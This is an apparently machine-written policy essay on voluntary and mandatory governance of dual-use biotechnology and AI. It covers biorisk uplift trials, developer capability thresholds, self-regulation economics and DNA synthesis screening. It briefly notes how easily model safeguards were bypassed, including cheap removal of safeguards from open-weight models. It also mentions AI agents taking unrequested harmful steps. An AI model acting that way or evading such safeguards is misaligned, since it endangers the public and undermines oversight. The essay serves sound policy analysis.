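# Voluntary Measures and Mandatory Oversight in the Governance of Dual-Use Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and AI

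## What are dual-use technologies, and how could they cause a catastrophe?

A dual-use technology is a technology, material or body of knowledge that people can use for legitimate purposes or to cause serious harm. Much of modern biology is dual-use, as are parts of chemistry, nuclear engineering and computing. These fields are hard to govern because useful and harmful work often rely on the same equipment, training and published papers, so a rule that stops harmful work usually hinders useful work too.

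Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute recently used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*, Hindustan Times reported in *Silicon meets DNA*. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The phages do not infect people, but the presenter of *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, called the experiment a warning sign. Nothing guarantees that the ability to write working viral genomes will remain limited to viruses that infect bacteria.

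Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Chemists use it to build particles that carry a cancer drug into a tumour, and a poisoner could in principle load a similar particle with a toxin. Nobody has built the self-copying machines that are the field's more famous worry. An everyday example in AI is software that finds flaws in other software. A company that learns of a flaw can repair it, but a criminal who learns of it first can use it to break in. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in November 2026, it found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

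Few misuses of these technologies would be catastrophic, meaning that they would kill or harm people on a very large scale, up to the whole world. Biology dominates the discussion of catastrophic risk because a contagious pathogen multiplies after release. A nerve agent harms people near it, whereas a virus can spread to other continents and keep killing for years. The most extreme case in the literature is mirror life, a hypothetical organism built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in nature. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) relay some scientists' warning that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and spread faster than anyone could produce countermeasures.

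### Four routes to harm

An agent studied for good reasons can escape a laboratory by accident, for example when a worker falls ill or a filter fails. Such leaks are not uncommon, according to a history of them by Chris Baraniuk in the *BMJ* that Homeland Security News Wire listed in *Our Picks*.

Most of the argument about AI concerns misuse by small groups, and the main historical case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, discussed below. A state programme has advantages over a cult, including government funding, trained staff and police protection. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that bans such weapons. Deliberate weapons programmes can also cause accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people.

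The newest route is an AI system that takes harmful steps nobody asked for. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence yet that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, bought materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent, but argues that the danger still deserves attention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and risks, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed this rating to its greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

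The routes to catastrophe matter for policy because a safeguard can work well against one and do nothing against another. Better ventilation and training prevent accidents but do not stop a government that wants a weapon. Suppliers that check their customers may hinder a cult but will hardly slow an army with its own factories.

### From professional norms to treaties

A voluntary measure is a safeguard that an organisation adopts without being legally required to and can drop without legal penalty. When a whole industry or profession writes, applies and polices its own rules, this is usually called self-regulation. Under mandatory oversight, the law imposes duties, a public authority or approved auditor checks compliance, and breaches carry penalties. Several other instruments fall between these, and the table lists them in rough order of legal force.

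| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a breach costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norm | Members of a profession who care what colleagues think | Reputation | A virologist leaves a risky method out of a paper |
| Industry code | Companies that sign up | Bad publicity, or expulsion from the group | DNA suppliers agree to check orders and customers |
| Funding condition | Anyone who takes the money | The grant | A government refuses to pay for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous |
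| Liability | Anyone a court can reach | Damages, after the harm | Injured people sue a manufacturer |
| Licensing | Everyone who wants to do the activity | The permission, and sometimes prosecution | US laboratories register before they hold a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on an official list |
| Audits with penalties | Every organisation the law names | Fines or closure | An inspector shuts an unsafe plant |
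| Treaty | States that join | Diplomatic pressure or sanctions | The Biological Weapons Convention |

Legal force does not guarantee practical effect, and the treaty row is the clearest example. A treaty is the only instrument here that binds governments, but no police force enforces it. Liability can influence a company with assets to lose, but not somebody planning mass murder, and no defendant could pay for the damage from a true catastrophe.

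"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are therefore the ends of a scale, and much governance falls between them. Funding conditions are the clearest example. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that two recent US policies prohibit federal funding for certain research on pathogens and toxins and require review of some of it. Such a rule is compulsory for a university that depends on federal grants, but a privately funded laboratory can ignore it. An industry code can also have more effect than its legal status suggests if large customers refuse to buy from companies that haven't adopted it, and a statute may have less if nobody inspects for compliance.

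Voluntary measures can also become mandatory. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are policies that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities a model reaches. They wrote that most such efforts were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

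### How likely is an engineered epidemic?

There is hardly any track record to show how dual-use technologies could cause a catastrophe. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread either anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's, and the anthrax letters mailed to American media and politicians in 2001. Neither came close to causing a catastrophe.

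The remaining evidence is expert opinion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked specialists in biosecurity and biology for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. At constant rates, the chance over ten years would be about 3% or 14%, respectively. The latest models now score about as well as such teams, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which meets the survey's condition for the higher figure. Still, these are informed guesses about something that has never happened, and 100,000 deaths would be few for a global catastrophe. The figures are useful mainly for showing that specialists consider such an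 epidemic improbable in any one year but far from negligible over a few decades.

Sceptics think such numbers are too high. They argue that a lack of instructions was never the obstacle. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that published protocols for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, and that people are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that no protocol contains. Even moving a small volume of liquid correctly depends on touch and timing, and students may need more than fifty attempts to get it right. Biologists learn such skills as surgeons and plumbers do, by failing repeatedly beside someone who already has them, so training a chatbot on every paper does not by itself enable it to pass them on.

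Aum Shinrikyo is the sceptics' best case. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician. Bleek relates that between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and then anthrax, and sprayed large volumes of liquid from trucks near naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Apparently no one fell ill. One member slipped into a production tank, nearly drowned, and showed no symptoms afterwards. The group turned to chemical weapons instead, and in 1995 attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

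Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain, and that several further obstacles would have stopped it if it had. Its biological chief had no hands-on experience with bacteria, which fits the sceptics' argument. But Bleek blames the failure on bungling as much as on the difficulty of the task, and a later group might be more competent. The cult also kept trying for years despite its failures.

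Two details of the story also bear on what rules can achieve. Aum chose not to order its bacteria from the legitimate collections that supply laboratories, and turned to worse sources instead. Bleek presumes the cult feared that an order would lead investigators back to it. And when neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building in 1993, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

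### Are the barriers falling?

Those who think so point to cost and access. Hindustan Times notes that recipes for biological agents have become widely available, gene editing is routine, and some laboratory kits sell online for a few hundred dollars. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also offer help with problems that used to require a colleague. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio, leading human experts averaged 22% and recent models scored 55% to 61%. These scores matter because troubleshooting is close to what sceptics mean by tacit knowledge.

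Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly nine in ten said the models' safeguards had given them little difficulty in obtaining dual-use information. Safeguards are weaker still on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era: Q&A with Steph Guerra* (2026), Guerra, the leader of a RAND team, said the team had found such models about as capable as the leading commercial ones, and their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. Guerra added that getting information out of a model is "one small step" in a long process that also includes obtaining materials, building and testing an agent, and releasing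 it.

The non-profit Active Site set out to measure the gap between answering questions about viruses and producing one in a laboratory. A co-author of the study explained the motive in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that ability would carry over to laboratory work.

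Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience around Boston, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

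Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference on that measure. Finer measures favored the AI group. In that group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI help multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success.

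This gives some reassurance against a large effect, since anything above 2.6 times looks unlikely, but much less against a moderate one. The team had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but the rate was about 6% in both groups. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concedes that, with rates this low, one or two lucky participants could swing the headline result. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

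The result also supports the tacit-knowledge argument less clearly than its headline suggests. Far more beginners kept cells alive than the researchers had expected, even though people traditionally learn this skill from a mentor. And when SecureBio and RAND analysts reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, they found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Part of the barrier was therefore the models' errors, which developers can fix more easily than a novice's lack of manual skill. But the trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and every reagent and never required participants to join the steps into one continuous project.

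The trial also used models from mid-2025. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 were available at the start, and GPT-5 became available more than halfway through. Several generations of models have followed. Beginners may also be the wrong people to focus on. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. There were five cases, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company acted voluntarily. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher's article in War on the Rocks, also argues that the near-term danger comes from moderately skilled people, whom AI tools can already help to alter existing viruses. According to the article, the tools cannot create a virus from scratch or remove the need for a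 supply chain. This middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme, though no trial has tested it the way Active Site tested novices.

### What developers reported in 2026

For newer models, the evidence comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

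Its successor, Mythos 5.2, followed in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with stronger biology safeguards, and lets biomedical research organisations apply for the less restricted version. The company again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Extracts from its system card, printed in the newsletter thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describe an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures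 of judgment", such as mistaking small variations on old work for new ideas.

Infobae reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter related model, Sol, as High for biological and chemical capability. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, High was roughly equivalent to Anthropic's CB-1. According to passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), two specialists in pandemic science tried to get new threat ideas from a version of Astra without safeguards and concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel.

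The most recent outside test is consistent with this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found that the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. That was about three points higher than its predecessor, though it scored lower than its predecessor on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability, but the model scored far above the median expert on every knowledge test SecureBio ran.

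None of these results establishes an agreed point at which a capability becomes too dangerous to release. In an exploratory test described in OpenAI's system card for Astra, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. The project was equivalent to several weeks of work. OpenAI admitted, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that it had no threshold yet for what would count as concerning. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but similarly complained that the scores had gone up and the company had not made clear what score would have changed its decision.

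## When can an industry be expected to regulate itself?

AI companies currently set their own danger thresholds and judge their own models against them. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators have policed themselves for decades, and their records offer some evidence of when self-regulation works. Economic theory gives reasons to expect it to work poorly, particularly where the harm is rare and enormous.

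### Why firms spend too little on preventing catastrophes

A company deciding whether to buy a safeguard weighs its price against the losses the company itself expects to avoid. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would have no connection with the company whose product or mistake made it possible. The company has no need to include their losses in its calculation unless a court or regulator forces it to. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

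Lawsuits give companies only a limited incentive to take care. A firm worth $100 million can lose at most $100 million, whether it has caused $100 million of damage or $10 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among several problems that lead companies to take too little care. Competition is another, because a company that skips safeguards can charge less than its rivals or reach the market sooner. AI developers also face this pressure.

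A made-up example shows how these problems combine. Two firms sell the same hazardous product, and each is worth $100 million and earns $10 million a year. Safeguards cost a firm $3 million a year and remove its risk of an accident. A careless firm, meaning one without safeguards, has a 2% chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to outsiders. The accident would also bankrupt both firms, because the public would turn against the industry, so each careless firm costs itself and its rival an expected $2 million each per year. A careless firm also takes $2 million of business from a careful one by charging less.

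| Expected yearly profit, $ million | Firm B careful | Firm B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | A 7, B 7 | A 3, B 10 |
| **Firm A careless** | A 10, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |

Firm A earns $3 million more by being careless, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each therefore ends up with $6 million instead of the $7 million it would have earned if both were careful. By saving $6 million on safeguards, the two firms expose outsiders to an expected loss of about $400 million a year.

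The firms have a reason to agree on a code of conduct, since each would gain $1 million if both kept to it. But each has a reason to break the code once the other has complied. A penalty of more than $3 million would remove the temptation if every breach were caught. If inspectors caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed $6 million.

The firms in this example want a code because they share a reputation. If an accident ruined only the firm that caused it, two careless firms would earn $8 million each, and neither would want a code. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost of failing to self-regulate. That gives companies a motive to write rules together, but it does not make any one of them comply.

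In the example, one careful firm at least halves the risk of an accident. Deliberate misuse is harder to reduce this way, because a buyer with bad intentions can keep trying suppliers until one asks no questions. Everyone's safety then depends on the least careful supplier. This is called the weakest-link problem, and companies that sell synthetic DNA are a standard case. Careful suppliers can still help by driving such buyers to inferior sources, as apparently happened with Aum Shinrikyo.

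### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions are not enough if many people can each take a risky step alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrate this with the rabbits of Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one person to do it. The grazier Thomas Austin released some, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

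Suppose that *n* actors consider a project that would in fact do more harm than good, and that each wrongly judges it worthwhile with probability *p*. One actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If they judge independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, the chance is about 23% for five actors, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. The average judgement of a group usually improves as the group grows, but here the most optimistic member decides, and the highest estimate tends to be more inflated in larger groups.

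Independence is a strong assumption, because experts in one field read the same papers and share blind spots. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten each actor errs with probability 2%, while in the tenth the whole field believes a misleading result and each actor errs with probability 32%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 goes ahead falls from 64% to about 40%. If all 20 always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 5%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but when the whole field is wrong, a vote among its members won't help.

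Differences in caution have the opposite effect. If one actor has a 50% chance of going ahead and the other 19 have about 2.6% each, the average is again 5% but the combined chance is 70%. Actors also react to one another. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out and he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. The 64% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any real field. Still, adding people who can act alone adds risk unless everyone always agrees.

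Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. In one version of their model, each of four actors should go ahead only if they estimate that the project is better than break-even by at least one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. A majority vote does about as well as any method they tried. Scientists have sometimes held back without being legally required to. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA until they could meet to discuss its safety. But national rules can recreate the problem between countries, since the most permissive country then decides for everyone. The same reasoning counts against vetoes, because if every member of a group can block a decision, the most pessimistic member will block too many projects.

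*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that humanity owes a lot to people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have improved history, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that the good outcomes may amount to one lucky bet on science, in which many people took part. Neither reply is conclusive, but the objection is weaker where a mistake would be both irreversible and very large, because the gains from earlier mavericks are then a poor guide to the possible loss.

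### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy, and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks that if a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, many cities would have been destroyed before governments could control the materials.

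Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes. Countries also cannot reliably solve the gravest problems they share, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

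He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** a weapon so easy to make and so destructive that some small group will use it.
- **Type 2a:** a technology that gives powerful actors strong reasons to cause destruction, such as a weapon that rewards whichever side strikes first.
- **Type 2b:** a technology that leads very many people each to do a little damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
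- **Type 0:** a technology with a hidden danger, which even cautious and well-coordinated people would release by mistake.

Biology matters most for Type 1. Bostrom imagines a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. If such an agent existed, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years under present conditions. An industry code could do little to prevent this, because the people who sign it are not the ones who want to use the weapon.

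Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, better policing or international cooperation might prevent the disaster. He thinks that dealing with black balls in general would require far stronger versions of both. For a biological weapon that anyone could make, it would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere.

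Critics often miss that this conclusion is conditional. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Bostrom as writing that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. Nobody knows that probability. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns against relying too heavily on governance. Surveillance on that scale would create serious dangers, including the abuse of concentrated power. Bostrom also lists narrower measures that give partial protection, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. These are much easier to defend because they make sense even if the hypothesis is false.

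### The chemical industry's test

The best evidence on self-regulation in a hazardous industry comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it.

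The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission limits. For example, a member had to work on reducing waste but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

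King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then scored the plant by how far it was above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and type.

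Members were dirtier than comparable firms, as well as larger and better known. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members relative to others in their sector. The gap was small, about a tenth of the usual spread in yearly improvement between firms, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that members did no better than non-members is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the programme made them worse.

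King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties in Responsible Care. A poor performer could join, benefit from the group's reputation and change little, and outsiders would find it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones. The programme also protected the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing what people think as well as by cutting pollution. In *Policing Pollution*, Gunningham (1994) had already identified collective-action problems in the programme.

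There are other ways to read the numbers. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention towards companies outside it. A comparison of members with non-members would count that benefit against the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Even if the programme failed to cut routine pollution, it might still have made large accidents less likely.

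The industry later changed the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. This was still self-regulation, because the association imposed the requirement, not the law, but it addressed the weakness that King and Lenox had found. Their data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether the change worked.

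### Why nuclear operators may have done better

The American nuclear industry started poorly. Johnson and Prosnitz (2017), in *Maintaining Innovation and Security in Biotechnology*, a summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that the government promoted nuclear power while spending too little on research into its risks. A 1957 law reduced the industry's liability for accidents, and regulators left much of the safety work to the operators. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

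US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after one company's accident at Three Mile Island turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared risk. INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who are harder to fool than a general auditor. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the institute's ratings, so a bad inspection can cost a company money.

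The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own findings on an operator to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of closure is the large penalty missing from the two-firm example. The temptation to cheat was also smaller than in chemicals, because there were few operators and government regulation limited competition between them.

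Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to say how much credit it deserves, because the government was also tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island.

Insurers can inspect clients, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, but Trout notes that some have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurance is most useful as regulation for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. But Trout expects the right kind of insurer for AI to emerge only if a law requires developers to buy cover.

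### When self-regulation has worked

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed this mixture of private rules and public force into a general theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, a regulator persuades and advises, which costs little and suits companies that mean to comply. If a company keeps breaking the rules, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and finally takes away its licence. Regulators rarely need the harshest penalties, but persuasion works better when everyone knows they are available. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed that companies write their own safety rules for a public agency to approve and enforce.

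Gradual escalation suits hazards that give plenty of warning. An inspector who finds a leaking valve can start gently and get tougher if the valve still leaks next year. A regulator cannot respond step by step to a pathogen that has already escaped, so for catastrophic risks it has to escalate in response to breaches of safeguards and near misses. Somebody outside the company therefore has to know about these incidents.

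*Towards Good Governance on Dual-Use Biotechnology for Global Sustainable Development* (2021) argues that the public and even a scientist's own institution may be unable to see a biotechnology project's risks, and that reviews by fellow experts can make the field more closed. Peer inspection worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly because it was backed by a separate agency with its own inspectors.

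According to King in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the more effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They also often have third parties check compliance, and they give members a forum to revise the rules. The nuclear case suggests that self-regulation also works better when there are few companies, they compete little on price, and they expect to suffer for one another's mistakes.

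Someone must also be able to tell whether the rules are working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions every year, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The risk of a catastrophe is even harder to measure, because a careless company can go decades without one by luck.

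## Has voluntary screening of synthetic DNA orders worked?

Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA by entering the sequence they want on a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives about a week later. Since the early 2000s, many suppliers have checked both the order and the customer before shipping, a practice known as synthesis screening, although no US law required it. Most of the leading companies adopted screening at their own expense. But other companies never did, and when researchers tested 38 suppliers in 2023, nearly all shipped DNA from a pandemic virus.

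### From order to shipment

Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with a database of known ones. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, describes the usual "best match" method. If the closest match comes from a harmful pathogen, the software flags the order and the company's experts check it for a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. False alarms are common because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones.

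EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which grew out of workshops with suppliers and officials, recommends two levels of customer check. A company should confirm every customer's identity, using at least a name, institution, address, phone number and email. Software can do most of this. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the company should also establish that the customer has a legitimate, safe and peaceful use for it. A member of staff usually does this by looking up the customer's employer and publications and checking sanctions lists.

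If doubts remain about an order, the industry's main protocol requires the supplier to refuse it and notify the FBI or another law enforcement agency. Suppliers also keep their records for at least eight years so investigators can trace an order later.

Most flagged orders turn out to be harmless. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory asked Blue Heron, a supplier in Washington State, for 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever and had been discovered in Zambia less than a year earlier. The laboratory wanted two genes for the virus's coat, presumably to develop a vaccine, and Blue Heron filled the order after a review. According to *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the company had detected many pathogen sequences by about 2010 but had not found a customer with malicious intent. Suppliers therefore pay for checks that almost never catch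 anyone, which makes screening an easy expense to cut.

### Why DNA suppliers are a good place to check

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, compares DNA synthesis with more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for smallpox genes reveals far more about a buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes. Long, accurate DNA is also difficult to make, so relatively few companies sell it.

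Screening still leaves other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Someone who already has a live pathogen can modify it without building a genome from scratch, and IFP considers collections of live pathogens about as important to secure as DNA synthesis. Aum Shinrikyo tried to grow natural bacteria, so DNA screening would not have affected its efforts. Short strands of DNA, which laboratories can join into longer ones, come from up to five times as many manufacturers as longer strands do. A benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, removes the need to order it from a supplier, though few laboratories have one so far.

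### How the voluntary system developed

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built a working poliovirus from its published sequence and DNA they had bought commercially. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, told the *New York Times* that the work was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) point out in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that virologists were not surprised, since others had produced poliovirus from copied DNA two decades earlier. Unlike those earlier researchers, the Stony Brook team needed no natural virus to start with. According to IFP, the project cost $300,000, and the equivalent DNA would now cost less than $1,000.

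Blue Heron began testing screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001, but many other suppliers did not screen. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a small fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to harmonise their checks. They also wanted to influence future legislation because they feared that a 2004 law on smallpox could make a supplier an unwitting accomplice to a serious crime. The consortium agreed on a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but it depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

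In 2009 the two largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human experts with software that checked orders against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which the companies would update frequently. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the plan after other companies and outside critics objected. That November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose Harmonized Screening Protocol kept human review. Peer pressure had stopped companies from competing by weakening their screening, at least among the leading firms. But the five founders wrote the protocol in secret, and smaller suppliers worried that they would have no say in later changes.

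In 2006, a US federal advisory board recommended requiring suppliers to screen orders, but officials chose voluntary guidance instead. According to *Double-Edged DNA*, they were concerned that binding rules might hinder research, put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign ones, and go out of date quickly as the field changed. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the guidance in 2010. Some in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than companies already followed.

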